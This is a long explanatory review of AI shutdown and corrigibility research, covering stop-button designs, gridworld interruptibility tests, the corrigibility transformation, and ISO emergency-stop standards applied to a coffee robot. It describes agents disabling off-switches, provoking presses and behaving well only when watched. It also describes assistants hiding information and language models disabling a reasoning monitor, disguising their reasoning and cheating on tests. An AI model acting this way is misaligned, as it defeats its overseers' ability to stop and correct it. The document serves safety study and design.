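A robot with the fixed rule prefers to test while she sleeps, and would give up about half a point to do so for the sake of the next trip. A robot that understands why she is silent prefers to test while she watches. Both can predict her behaviour well, so better predictions would not correct the first robot's preference.

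Armstrong and colleagues would remedy this by defining the goal by what would have happened without the machine's interference. A machine told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour's time can write the note itself. It gains nothing by forging the note if it is told instead to maximise the reward that someone would have written had the machine never been turned on.

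A test of this used a small grid, where a program could move to either parent and then collect money or a stethoscope, losing 0.1 points per step. The mother's answer counted as correct. The ordinary program pursued whatever answer it had received, while the counterfactual program pursued whatever the mother would have said if asked.

| Parents' answers | Ordinary program, by its own reckoning | Ordinary program, true score | Counterfactual program |
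|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each at random | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

When both parents would say doctor, the ordinary program avoids asking. It can predict the answer, but until a parent gives it, banker still counts for half of the program's goal, so it goes straight for the money. A robot that crosses the rug only when nobody is near the button would be doing much the same. When the parents answer at random, the program asks the father only because he is closer.

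The remedy requires designers to specify precisely, in advance, what would have happened, including what counts as "asking". Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is a problem for a stop button, since people want one so that they can correct a machine that is already running.

### When the machine changes what she wants

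The condition also assumes that the person has fixed values to learn. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, consider machines that can change a person's values. In one example, a program can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. The first exposure is worth −100 by his original values, but it makes him a believer, and each further exposure is worth 100 by his new values. A program that scores each step by what Bob values at the time will convert him if it plans over at least three steps.

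Holding the program to Bob's original values removes that incentive, but if he already believes in conspiracies, the program will keep him that way. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about a therapy chatbot that learns a user's current preferences and then encourages unhealthy habits of thought that the user might have come to question. They compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing values should count. Each either permits influence that seems wrong or is so cautious that in many situations the machine may do nothing. This matters for a machine that talks to people all day, but hardly at all for a household robot and a rug.

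### What she gets to see

A machine can influence whether a person presses the button without changing her values, because she decides based on what she sees. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) ask in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* whether an assistant that fully shares a person's goal would ever hide things from her. They count an action as interference if another action would have had the same effect on the world and given her strictly more information. They find that even a perfect assistant sometimes interferes, for benign reasons.

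An assistant may hide information from a person to convey something that only it knows. For example, she is about to install one of ten versions of a program, and the assistant knows which of them work with her other software. It cannot talk to her, but it can remove entries from the list she sees. By hiding the versions that won't work, it makes sure that she picks one that will. If she knows that the assistant does this, she learns more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always a best pair of policies, one for the person and one for the assistant, that avoids interference, if interference is judged by the assistant's whole policy, as she understands it, rather than by single actions. If the assistant can tell her what it knows, it doesn't need to hide entries, though messages take time to read and she may misunderstand them.

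The assistant may mislead her in order to learn what she likes. Suppose it will later have to choose for her between computers built for graphics processors and computers built for ordinary ones, but both computers available today are the ordinary kind. If it makes one of them look like a graphics machine, her choice will reveal her preference. If she told the assistant what she prefers, it would no longer have this reason to mislead her. This case is more troubling than the filtered list because the assistant misleads her about a choice she is really making.

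The machine may also act to spare the person a mistake. Suppose β is 1 and she has to choose between two settings of a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A full manual would tell her which is better and by how much, while a summary would tell her only which is better.

- With the summary, she compares an average of 4 with 0. She picks the better setting 98.2% of the time and gets 3.93 on average.
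- With the manual, she picks the better setting 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7, but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1. She gets 3.86 on average.

The gain is small and depends entirely on assuming that the person takes more care when more seems to be at stake. A robot could use the same reasoning to justify hiding minor risks from its supervisor, by arguing that she would decide better without hearing about them.

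Emmons and colleagues also simulated a person choosing among five products, each with one quality that she could see and one that only the assistant might know. The assistant could hide products from her. When it knew nothing that she didn't, hiding products always lowered the average result. The more it knew, the more products it had to hide to get the best average result. When she chose almost at random, it did best by hiding four of the five, even if it knew less than she did, which amounts to making the decision for her, as with the toddler in the self-driving car.

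### If the goal is not shared

The results about private information and interference assume that the machine and the person have the same payoff. This assumption guarantees that more information never lowers the best result they can reach together, and that either can take over the decision when it knows what the other knows. Without a shared payoff, neither guarantee holds, and open communication is no longer a remedy for interference because the person can't rely on what the machine tells her. For example, the warehouse robot's question works as a warning only if the accident would also lower the robot's payoff.

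One of Emmons and colleagues' examples shows how much the assistant's goal matters. An assistant installs software for a user on a remote computer where error logging is switched off, and the installation fails half the time. If the user then runs an experiment, she gains 1 point if the installation worked and loses 2 if it failed. Without a log, she does better not to run it. An assistant that shares her goal switches the log back on, which gains her 0.5 points on average because she can run the experiment only when the installation worked. But they note that earlier work found that training a model on human ratings can reward it for hiding error messages.

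Rigging, by contrast, does not require an initial conflict of goals. The child in Armstrong and colleagues' example wants only to do well by whatever goal it ends up with. The harm comes from letting the learner's actions determine that goal.

The assistant in the file game bypasses the person for her own good. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* argues that this can still be a problem, because a payoff function may not capture everything a person wants. Suppose legacy code on version 2.0 also wipes her backups and is really worth −20 to her, while the assistant still counts it as −1. If the assistant runs legacy code without asking, her average payoff is (3 − 20 + 0 + 5)/4 = −3. If it always waited, she would stop it every time and lose nothing.

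## Can a machine be made to accept stops without relying on its uncertainty?

A robot that leaves its stop button working because it is uncertain about a person's goal loses that reason once it has learned all it can about the goal, or concludes that she makes too many mistakes. Thornley describes what people want from a stop button without mentioning uncertainty. The machine should shut down when someone presses the button, should not try to prevent or cause a press, and should otherwise do its job competently. Several designs aim to achieve this directly by changing how a stop affects the machine's score, learning or preferences. A stop that cuts the power in hardware doesn't need such a design, but it works only if the machine cannot interfere with it.

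### Compensating the machine for a stop

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines someone sitting with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. This does not prevent misbehaviour, because the AI can take control of the detonator or of the person. Armstrong's idea is to make the AI indifferent, so that it has no reason to bother. Soares and colleagues do this with a corrected score:

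score after a press = shutdown score + expected task score without a press − expected shutdown score after a press

The shutdown score measures how well the machine shuts down. The other two terms depend only on what the machine did before the press, so after the press its best option is to shut down properly. Before the press, the two shutdown terms cancel on average, so the machine's expected score is the same whether the button is pressed or not.

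The coffee robot in the first section had a fixed stop score, and a biscuit or a spill was enough to make it interfere with the button. The corrected score changes with the value of finishing, and interfering still takes 1 point off.

| Value of finishing | Leave the button alone | Disable it | Provoke a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 14, with a biscuit | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| 5, after a spill | 5 | 4 | 4 |

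Soares and colleagues prove that such a machine will not give up any of its task score to change the chance that someone presses the stop button. This holds even if its goal is wrong or the person presses at random. Until someone presses the button, it behaves exactly like a machine that assigns zero probability to a press.

But the robot has no reason to keep the button working either. Suppose the coffee robot programs a trolley to carry the biscuits, and connecting the trolley to the stop button takes 0.1 points' worth of time. An unconnected trolley keeps rolling after a press, which gives a shutdown score of −100. With the connection, the robot scores 9.9 whether or not anyone presses. Without it, the robot scores 10 if nobody presses and −100 + 10 − (−100) = 10 if somebody does. It therefore leaves the trolley unconnected, however much damage the trolley might cause. Soares and colleagues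 doubt that this is easy to repair, because a machine that acts as if nobody will press has no use for a working button.

The correction can also lead the machine to cause a press. In their example, a coin toss is worth 10 points to the machine if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so just watching the toss is worth 5 on average. But the machine can build an arm that presses its own button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected task score without a press is 10, and the correction gives the machine 10 points after tails as well. They suggest basing the correction on what would have happened if nobody had pressed, which after tails is 0, but leave the details to future work.

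### Learning as if nobody had pressed

A machine may also learn to avoid stops while learning its task. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it in. If the robot treats these stops as part of the task, working outside seems worth much less, and the robot learns to stay indoors.

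Whether this happens depends on how the robot learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that estimate the value of each action in each situation. After every step, they move the estimate for the last action towards a target:

- Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the best next action
- Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a test called the off-switch gridworld. A program loses 1 point per step and earns 50 for reaching a goal at the end of a narrow corridor. One square in the corridor has a 50% chance of halting the program until the 100-step episode ends. A longer route passes over a button that disables the halting.

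Suppose going on from that square is worth 45, being held there is worth −90, and the detour over the button takes 4 extra steps, which makes it worth 41. Sarsa averages over what actually happens, so it values the square at (45 − 90)/2 = −22.5 and takes the detour. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, so it values the square at 45 and skips the detour. The halt replaces the program's move with a step into the wall, so Q-learning learns only that stepping into the wall wastes time. Its estimates always assume that the program will move on at the next step.

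Leike and colleagues trained two more powerful programs on the gridworld. A2C, which learns from its own behaviour much as Sarsa does, learned to use the button. Rainbow, which extends Q-learning, didn't learn to use it, but only because the researchers had it record the step into the wall instead of the move it had chosen. If it had recorded its chosen move, it would have learned that moving forward fails half the time.

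Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning's choices approach those that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Sarsa has the same property if its updates use the next action it would have chosen instead of the one the stop imposed. The proof requires the machine to keep trying every action in every situation, so early in training a press of the stop button must sometimes have no effect. The chance that a press works can then rise towards certainty. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether methods that adjust a policy directly, including many used to train language models, can have this property.

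A machine that ignores stops also ignores other things that override its actions. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) tested four methods on the off-switch gridworld and on a second gridworld where a bottle of whisky lies on the way to the goal. Drinking the whisky earns the agent a small reward but makes most of its later moves random.

| Method | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
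|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, using the action it would have chosen | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, using the action actually taken | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep those that score well, so they take account of everything that affects the score. In a third test, a supervisor first ran the policy in a simulation and blocked it in reality if it exploited a flaw in the reward. Evolution strategies learned to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. Q-learning tried to exploit the flaw in both, so the supervisor always caught it. Q-learning scored less reward, but Langlois and Everitt consider its behaviour arguably preferable because it shows the supervisor that the reward is faulty. They add that a designer can sometimes get the desired behaviour in both the switch and whisky tests by choosing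 which events the program treats as overrides and which as part of the world.

Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward is correct and that people stop the robot for other reasons, such as rain. If the reward is wrong, the same property keeps the robot from learning that it is. A coffee robot trained this way would still try to cross the rug after people had pressed the stop button a hundred times as it reached the edge. It would also set off with a full cup a minute before a nightly shutdown at two. Orseau and Armstrong note that scheduled stops, for which a machine ought to prepare, may need a completely different solution.

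### Ranking the switch above the task

Nayebi uses explicit objectives to make the machine accept stops. In order of priority, it should leave the decision to the person, preserve access to the switch, tell the truth, avoid lasting side effects and do its task. The weights are set so that nothing lower on the list can make up for failing to wait for the person's decision. Suppose the only objectives were waiting and doing the task, and the task was worth between −10 and 10 points. If waiting adds 11 points and acting alone subtracts 11, acting alone puts the machine 22 points behind, and the task can make up at most 20 of them.

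Nayebi proves that in the one-step game this machine always waits, however often the person makes mistakes. It therefore still has a reason to wait when it has nothing more to learn, but it would also wait for the toddler in the self-driving car.

The guarantee weakens gradually if the machine has learned its objectives imperfectly. The combined error is the planner's shortfall plus four times the largest error in the learned objectives. If the combined error is 1 point and each of the three safety margins in the proof is 100 points, the machine violates a safety objective with probability at most 3%.

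Soares and colleagues objected to penalties for blocking the button or deceiving people, because a machine that still gains by doing these things will look for ways to do them that the definitions do not cover. They compare such penalties to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread. Nayebi replies that with ranked objectives the remaining problem is the ordinary one of collecting enough data and generalising well from it. That is an improvement if the learning errors stay small, but the proof requires them to be small in every possible situation, including the rare ones that a capable machine would find by searching.

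In the one-step version, the switch objective penalises any change in the probability that the switch works, so taken literally it would also penalise repairing a broken switch. Nayebi proves that a machine can satisfy the shutdown conditions and still do harm on average. To rule that out, the person must stop the machine whenever she expects carrying on to be worse than stopping, and shutting down must not itself do harm on average.

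### Rewarding the machine as if it had refused

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) first gives the machine a way to refuse a stop without losing any reward, so it has no reason to sacrifice reward by preventing stops in other ways, such as taking a detour to a button. The method then removes the machine's reason to refuse. For each action, the machine predicts how much reward it would get under its original goal if it took the action and refused all stops. It receives this prediction as its reward as soon as it chooses the action, plus a small bonus if it accepts stops. It maximizes only this immediate reward.

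With the numbers from the off-switch gridworld and a bonus of 1 point, the scores are as follows.

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse stops | 45 | 45 |
| Go straight, accept stops | −22.5 | 46 |
| Disable the halting first, refuse stops | 41 | 41 |
| Disable the halting first, accept stops | 41 | 42 |

The machine now goes straight to the goal and accepts a stop if one comes. Hudson proves that the method works for nearly any goal, as long as preserving the goal is not itself part of the goal. Until someone requests a stop, the machine does as well as it would under the original goal. The off-switch game, by contrast, requires a machine that already aims at what the person wants, and Hudson calls building one a difficult open problem.

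Hudson also tried the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in the prompt. The models had to write code for tests that they could pass only by cheating. They were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it found plans to cheat. When they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73% of cases under the ordinary goal and 1% under the transformed one. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. They still cheated about 92% of the time, because the transformation changes only how a machine responds to a stop.

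Some of the gaps in indifference remain. The machine has no reason to avoid blocking stops if doing so has no downside for it, so Hudson advises building the stop channel so that disrupting it always has some downside. An extended version penalises creating other machines that would resist stops, which addresses the unconnected trolley, but the designer has to specify which actions create such machines. The machine must also learn what would happen if it refused a stop. Hudson suggests that during training, the stops it accepts should take effect only some of the time, so here too, people have to let some stops fail.

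### No preference about when to stop

Thornley's own proposal is to build machines that have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. The coffee robot would prefer a full trip worth 14 to a full trip worth 10, but would have no preference between either of them and a run that ends early at the rug. This differs from giving the trip and the stop equal scores. If the scores were equal, adding a biscuit to one option would make the robot prefer it, whereas under Thornley's proposal the robot would still have no preference.

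Thorstad describes how Cullen and colleagues trained programs to behave this way. The programs collected coins on a grid where a button lengthened the run. The training reward encouraged them to end up with short and long runs equally often, and to collect as many coins as possible in whatever time they had. They came close to the best possible result on both measures.

Thorstad objects that this can waste a great deal of value. If a short run yields 1 coin and a long run yields 10, a program that chooses between them at random collects 5.5 coins on average, when it could have collected 10. In general, the loss has no upper limit. Thorstad compares such a program to a tax dodger who reasons that he is better off keeping the money whether or not he is jailed, and so overlooks that not paying makes jail more likely. Hudson similarly objects that such a machine treats even a tiny chance of surviving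 a shutdown command as a certainty.

Part of this loss is intentional, because a machine that valued running longer would have a reason to resist being stopped. But the same lack of preference applies to harmless ways of running longer, so a coffee robot with a low battery might recharge only half the time. Thorstad argues that before accepting such losses, people should establish how likely machines are to resist a shutdown when it matters. This is reasonable for a design that makes a machine much less useful, but less so for one like Hudson's, which only slightly reduces how well the machine does its task.

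Thornley's proposal also avoids the argument in *The Veto Variable* that human override is a disadvantage to any machine with a settled goal, because that argument depends on the machine being able to compare all outcomes on a single scale. Giving the machine a benevolent goal would not solve the problem, since it could still influence the few people who hold the switch with little effect on everyone's total welfare.

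### Obeying a stop and learning from it

A machine that is indifferent to stops does not use the information in them. In the heirloom example, where the person never makes a mistake, an uncertain robot would give up nearly 4 points to keep the button. Suppose the designer adds the correction that Soares and colleagues suggest, which scores a stopped robot as if nobody had pressed the button. When the person stops the robot from ruining the heirloom, it still scores −20. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, the same as acting, so the robot no longer has a reason to protect the button, though it has no reason to disable it either.

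By contrast, the timing of presses matters to a robot that learns from them. In an earlier example, a robot with a fixed rule for interpreting presses preferred to make its test crossing while the person was asleep.

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) have the robot learn what a person wants from her choices, but give an instruction to shut down absolute priority over everything it learns. No finite gain on the task can then justify ignoring the instruction, even if the robot has learned the wrong goal. But if the priority covers only instructions she has already given, the robot's task score still gives it a reason to keep her from giving one. The priority therefore also has to cover protecting her ability to give the instruction, and defining what protects it is as hard here as it is for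 Nayebi.

Another way is for people, or a separate program, to work out what a press meant and send the machine a corrected goal. Hudson's transformation allows this because it applies to changes of goal as well as to shutdown. In one of Hudson's experiments, a program earned points for picking both ripe and unripe fruit. Whenever it picked unripe fruit under supervision, an update switched it to a policy of picking only ripe fruit. The transformed program picked fruit much as if there were no updates, and accepted the updates it received. A program with a large reward for accepting updates often passed over ripe fruit next to it and went for supervised fruit to trigger an update.

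The timing of the test crossing would no longer affect the coffee robot's choice. Because it scores each option as if it will refuse the update, it values the next trip equally whether the person is watching or asleep during the test. To her, a test while she watches is worth more, because a press could prevent a bad crossing on the next trip. The robot will accept the update from either test, but it has no reason to choose the more informative one. People would have to arrange such tests themselves and keep the button working.

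## How should a stop that also teaches the machine be built and tested?

A designer can keep the stop button working by splitting its job into two parts. One part halts the machine regardless of what the machine has inferred. The other part later uses a record of the halt to infer what the person wanted. Machine-safety standards contain detailed rules for the halt, and robot-learning studies cover parts of the inference. The combined design described here follows from the arguments in earlier sections, not from tests of a finished system.

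### A halt that works whatever the machine believes

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes general rules for emergency stops. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), also known as ISO 13850, applies to all machines except hand-held or hand-operated ones and those that an emergency stop would not make safer. It requires that

- a single human action triggers the stop
- the stop is available at all times and overrides every other function, without impairing protective ones such as fire suppression
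- the machine stays stopped, and ignores start commands, until someone deliberately resets it
- the reset does not itself start the machine
- people can decide to press without having to consider the effects.

The simplest way for the coffee robot to meet these rules is a separate circuit from the button to its motors' power supply. The learning software can read this circuit but not change it. As the earlier sections explain, a robot has a reason to ignore the person if it is sure that the rug is worthless or that she mostly presses the button by mistake. With a separate circuit, the button cuts power to the motors whatever the robot believes.

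A robot that can move might still block the button or roll out of range of a remote control. If the remote sends a steady signal and the robot halts whenever it loses that signal, jamming the signal or rolling out of range only stops the robot. This gives jamming the kind of downside that Hudson recommends.

ISO 10218, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, covers industrial robots. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains what changed in the 2025 edition, which manufacturers have been able to use since September 2026 to show that they comply with the EU's machinery law. By default, an emergency stop must reach a reliability level called PL c, which allows up to about three dangerous failures per million hours. A protective stop, triggered by a device such as a light curtain, must reach PL d, which allows fewer than one.

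The emergency stop's lower requirement is consistent with ISO 13850, which treats the stop as a complement to other safeguards and forbids using it as a substitute for them. Leuze, which makes safety sensors, ranks it below technical protection because a person has to trigger it. The coffee robot should therefore also have a speed limit and a bumper that stops it on contact.

ISO 10218 excludes household robots. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, a revision of a 2014 standard, would cover the coffee robot, and its contents include stopping, restarting and autonomous decisions. ISO still listed the revision as a final draft in June 2026.

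### Where the machine should stop

Cutting the power is not always safe. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises the three categories of stop in IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines. The last column applies them to the coffee robot.

| Category | Power to the motors | Coffee robot with a full cup |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off at once | Its arm may go limp and drop the cup |
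| 1 | On until the robot has stopped, then off | It brakes steadily, then needs a way to hold the cup without power |
| 2 | Stays on | It stands still and holds the cup |

According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, machines may not use a category 2 stop in danger, even though it looks best for the coffee, because a motor with power can still move. A category 1 stop works if the arm has a brake that engages when the power goes off and a gripper that needs power only to open. Leuze notes that a vertical axis without a brake can drop after someone safely shuts off its compressed air.

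The designer also has to choose how hard the robot brakes. From half a metre per second, a robot braking at 0.5 m/s² stops in 1 second and 25 centimetres, while one braking at 2 m/s² stops in a quarter of a second and 6 centimetres. In a cup 8 centimetres wide, the coffee climbs the front wall by about 2 millimetres in the gentle stop and 8 in the hard one, and by more if it sloshes. Hard braking is right if a child runs in front of the robot, but if the person only wants the robot to wait, it could spill the coffee and stain the rug.

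Two buttons would resolve this. On the coffee robot, the emergency button would brake hard and the normal one gently. According to IBF Solutions, the new edition of ISO 10218 requires a "normal stop" for uses such as ending a shift, and this stop must not release the load by accident. It should also reduce misuse of the emergency stop.

Some machines are unsafe if they simply stop where they are. A car that halts in the fast lane of a motorway endangers its passengers, so a stop should usually take it to the hard shoulder. A two-legged robot falls over if it loses power. IEEE (2025), the engineers' association, says that most robot standards are written for machines that are fixed in place or stable without active balancing. ISO's committee draft *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* is meant to fill part of this gap.

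The designer should choose the safe state in advance, by fixed rules, and limit how long and how far the machine may travel to reach it. If the coffee robot used its learned reward function to choose instead, it might select the table by the armchair as the safest place for a hot cup, and finish its trip over the rug after the person had pressed stop.

### Stop first, infer afterwards

The robot should stop when the button is pressed, before working out whether the press is justified. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that crossing the rug is worth 2 if the rug does not matter and −3 if it does, standing still is worth 0, and β is 1. This time, though, the robot starts out 99% sure that the rug does not matter. A press raises the probability that it matters from 0.01 to 0.07. Crossing is still worth 1.6 on average, so a robot that relied on this calculation would keep going. A second press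 raises the probability to 0.39, which still leaves crossing slightly better than stopping. The robot would stop only after a third press, when it might already have crossed the rug.

A robot that halts at the first press can do the same calculation while stopped. If it concludes that the person pressed by mistake, the stop will have delayed her coffee by a minute. It has time to do this because the rule keeps it stopped until someone resets it.

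The learning program should use the press only as evidence of what the person wants. If presses also lowered the robot's score, the robot would have a reason to avoid them without improving its behaviour, like the simulated lander that never landed. The program also needs a record of what happened, containing what the earlier sections suggest.

| What to record | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Path so far | Door to edge of rug, cup full | She may have objected to something a moment earlier |
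| Planned continuation | Straight on over the rug | The press compares this with stopping |
| Times of press and standstill | 8:14:03.2 and 8:14:03.7 | To allow for her reaction time and check the brakes |
| Who pressed, and from where | The owner, in the armchair | People differ in reliability and in what they can see |
| Controls within reach | Both buttons, but not the arm | A stop means something else if she could have pushed the robot |
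| Her reason, if she gives one | "The rug" | A press alone leaves several causes open |

The robot should save its plan several times a second, because by the time a person presses the button, it may have already replaced the plan they objected to. It should also record when someone watched without pressing the button, because the lack of a press counts as evidence only if someone was watching.

The normal and emergency stop buttons may need different models of the person. The usual formula assumes that she compares stopping with carrying on, but under ISO 13850, people should press the emergency button without making that comparison. A normal stop therefore fits the formula better, while an emergency press mainly indicates that she saw something alarming.

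It is worth asking her why she pressed stop. In the earlier example where she might no longer want coffee, that explanation was almost as likely after the press as an objection to the rug. If she then says that she still wants coffee, the probability that the rug matters rises from 0.43 to 0.73.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes how a robot learning from demonstrations can choose which question to ask. In its example, someone showing a robot how to carry a coffee cup always keeps the cup upright but passes a laptop at varying distances. The laptop may not matter, or the person may have had too much else to attend to. The model gives each feature its own β, and if β is near 0 for the laptop, any weight on the laptop fits the demonstrations equally well.

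The robot measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations and compares this with simulations in which the demonstrator cares about the feature and simulations in which they don't. It then names the features that people probably neglected and asks for demonstrations that take them into account. In a simulation and a study with a real robot arm, this recovered the reward significantly better than asking at random or passively collecting more data. A robot that has only stops to learn from can't measure this variation, but it can ask about the point on which its remaining candidate rewards differ most.

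### Presses that the model cannot explain

Some presses should stop the robot without teaching it anything. A cover around the button prevents some accidental presses, and the model can allow for the rest by treating each press as weaker evidence, as in the example of the person who leans on the button. The learning program should also ignore presses made in drills, when someone tests the button on purpose. The robot should be told that a press was a drill only afterwards. Otherwise, it could learn to behave well only in drills.

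Anyone in the room should be able to stop the robot, but only a few people should be able to teach it, because some presses may be malicious. If a visitor's child presses the button for fun, the household misses one cup of coffee, but if the robot also learns from the press, it may avoid the rug for months.

The hardest case is a sincere press whose cause is missing from the model. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, detect such cases by having the robot infer β together with the reward function:

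P(r, β | input) ∝ P(input | r, β) × P(r, β)

If a candidate reward r explains what the person did, most of the probability goes to r with a high β. If no candidate does, the person's actions seem random under all of them, and most of the probability goes to low values of β. The candidates must all have the same scale, because β depends on the scale of the rewards.

Suppose the coffee robot's candidates differ only about the rug, and the person stops it three times in the hall, on bare floor. Carrying on there is worth 2 to her under both candidates, so the chance of a press is 0.12 if β is 1 and 0.5 if β is 0. If these two values start out equally likely, the three presses raise the probability that β is 0 to 0.99. The robot rightly learns nothing about the rug, whether she is pressing at random or objecting to something outside the model, such as the noise of the wheels near a sleeping baby.

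Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's candidates for what a person might want covered efficiency and the distances to the table and the laptop. When people tried to protect the laptop, the robot identified the right candidate with high confidence in ten of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which no candidate covered, the robot's confidence was low in every demonstration.

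The method failed from another starting position, where some paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop. The robot confidently concluded that these people cared about the laptop. Similarly, if the person stopped the coffee robot because a cat was asleep on the rug, the robot could wrongly conclude that the person cared about the rug. It could discover the mistake only on days when the cat slept elsewhere.

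In another study, 12 people pushed a moving robot arm to correct the height or angle of a cup. Estimating β made no significant difference when the robot's model included the feature they were correcting. When the model lacked that feature, estimating β brought the arm significantly closer to the desired behaviour than using a fixed β, and participants noticed less unwanted learning. The arm that estimated β checked whether a smaller push would have had the same effect on the features in its model, since a larger push than necessary suggests that the person wants to change something the model leaves out. A button press has neither force nor direction, so the coffee robot would usually need several presses to detect that something was missing. Even then, it could not determine whether its list of goals was incomplete or its model of how she chooses was wrong.

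When no candidate fits, Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot ask for clarification or, in some settings, ignore the correction and carry on with its task. With a stop button, the robot may decline to learn from the press but must still stop. In the off-switch game, a low estimate of β is also a reason to take the decision away from the person. A robot whose model left out the baby could therefore conclude that she was unreliable and that it should bypass her, when the error was in its model. The estimate should be used only to interpret presses, and a run of unexplained presses should trigger an alert to whoever maintains the model.

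### Review before restart

Under ISO 13850, the instructions must tell users to inspect a machine before they reset it. If the machine has learned from the stop, it makes sense for them to inspect its new behaviour too. Resetting the machine and accepting what it has learned should be separate decisions, so that someone who leaned on the button by accident can reset the machine and discard the update.

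She can judge an update by comparing routes, but not from a list of probabilities. A short preview could show the robot's routes before and after the update with a full cup, with an empty cup, in the hall, and with the rug rolled up. If she presses stop when the cup is full, for example, the updated robot may take the detour even when the cup is empty. The preview would show her this before the robot acts on it, and the robot would learn from her objection that only full cups matter. A program other than the robot's planner should choose the scenes, so that the robot cannot influence which changes she sees.

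Reviews take time, and people who have to approve every tiny change will soon approve everything. The robot could ask for a review only when an update changes its route in at least one of the scenes. It should also keep the previous version, because some bad updates will look fine in the preview.

### Testing the stop and the learning

ISO 10218 includes a mandatory annex on measuring stopping time and distance. Testers should take the same measurements on the coffee robot at full speed and with its heaviest load. They should repeat them with its learning software frozen, and again with its beliefs set to the worst case, in which it is certain that the rug is worthless and that the person presses the button at random. If the halt is separate from the learning software, the results will not change.

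Pressing the button many times is a weak test of reliability. After 300 presses without a failure, testers can be 95% confident only that fewer than 1% of presses fail. To confirm PL c by running the machine, they would need a million hours (114 years) without a dangerous failure, so engineers calculate it from the components' failure rates.

The next test is to press the button when nothing is wrong and observe how the robot recovers. Suppose the rug does not matter, the robot initially assigns a probability of 0.2 that it does, and no detour is available. One false press raises the probability to 0.67, which makes crossing worth less than standing still, so the robot stops bringing coffee. If it crossed once more and she let it, the probability would fall to 0.10, but because it no longer crosses, it never gets that evidence. Testers should therefore measure how long the robot takes to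 return to normal work, as well as how far its beliefs move. Asking the person would help the robot recover, as would a supervised crossing with a cup of water.

Fewer presses may mean that the robot has improved, but there are other explanations. The numbers in this table are invented to show how testers could tell the explanations apart.

| What has happened | Presses per 100 trips | Cups delivered | Stains per 100 unwatched trips |
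|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12 | 88 | 12 |
| The robot takes the detour | 1 | 99 | 1 |
| The robot waits at the door | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The robot crosses only when nobody is looking | 1 | 99 | 30 |
| The person has given up pressing | 1 | 99 | 12 |

Three of the rows after training have the same number of presses and deliveries and differ only in the last column. Someone has to score a random sample of trips, including trips on which nobody could have pressed, without knowing whether anyone pressed. People may also be reluctant to press, as Wang, Wang and colleagues found with their less reliable robot arm.

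The last test puts the robot in a simulation where it can disable its switch, as in the off-switch gridworld. Testers should vary how much the robot gains by disabling the switch and record how large the gain must be before it does so. They should also check whether the robot provokes people into pressing the switch or leaves a trolley it controls disconnected from the switch.

The robot's current beliefs may favour leaving the switch alone, so testers should also try giving it other beliefs. In the heirloom example, if the robot is 99% sure that crossing is good and thinks that the person errs 10% of the time, it gains about 0.8 points by bypassing her. A robot that relies only on uncertainty should fail this version of the test, while one with Hudson's transformed goal should pass. A robot that can tell the simulation from the kitchen may behave differently in each, so some trials should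 use the real button, with a second person standing by to cut the power.

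## Do current AI systems accept being stopped, and do they learn from it?

The most widely used AI agents in 2026 are language models that can run commands and edit files. Developers don't usually train them as assistance games. An agent trained another way has no calculated reason to keep a stop button working, so people have to test whether it accepts being stopped.

### Goals learned from comparisons

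A language model first learns to predict text. In a common next stage, which Benavoli and colleagues describe, the model writes two answers to the same request and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a *reward model*, a program that scores each answer. They usually fit it using the formula for a noisily rational choice, with β set to 1.

In reinforcement learning, the language model then writes many more answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also reward agents for results that a program can check, such as code that passes its tests.

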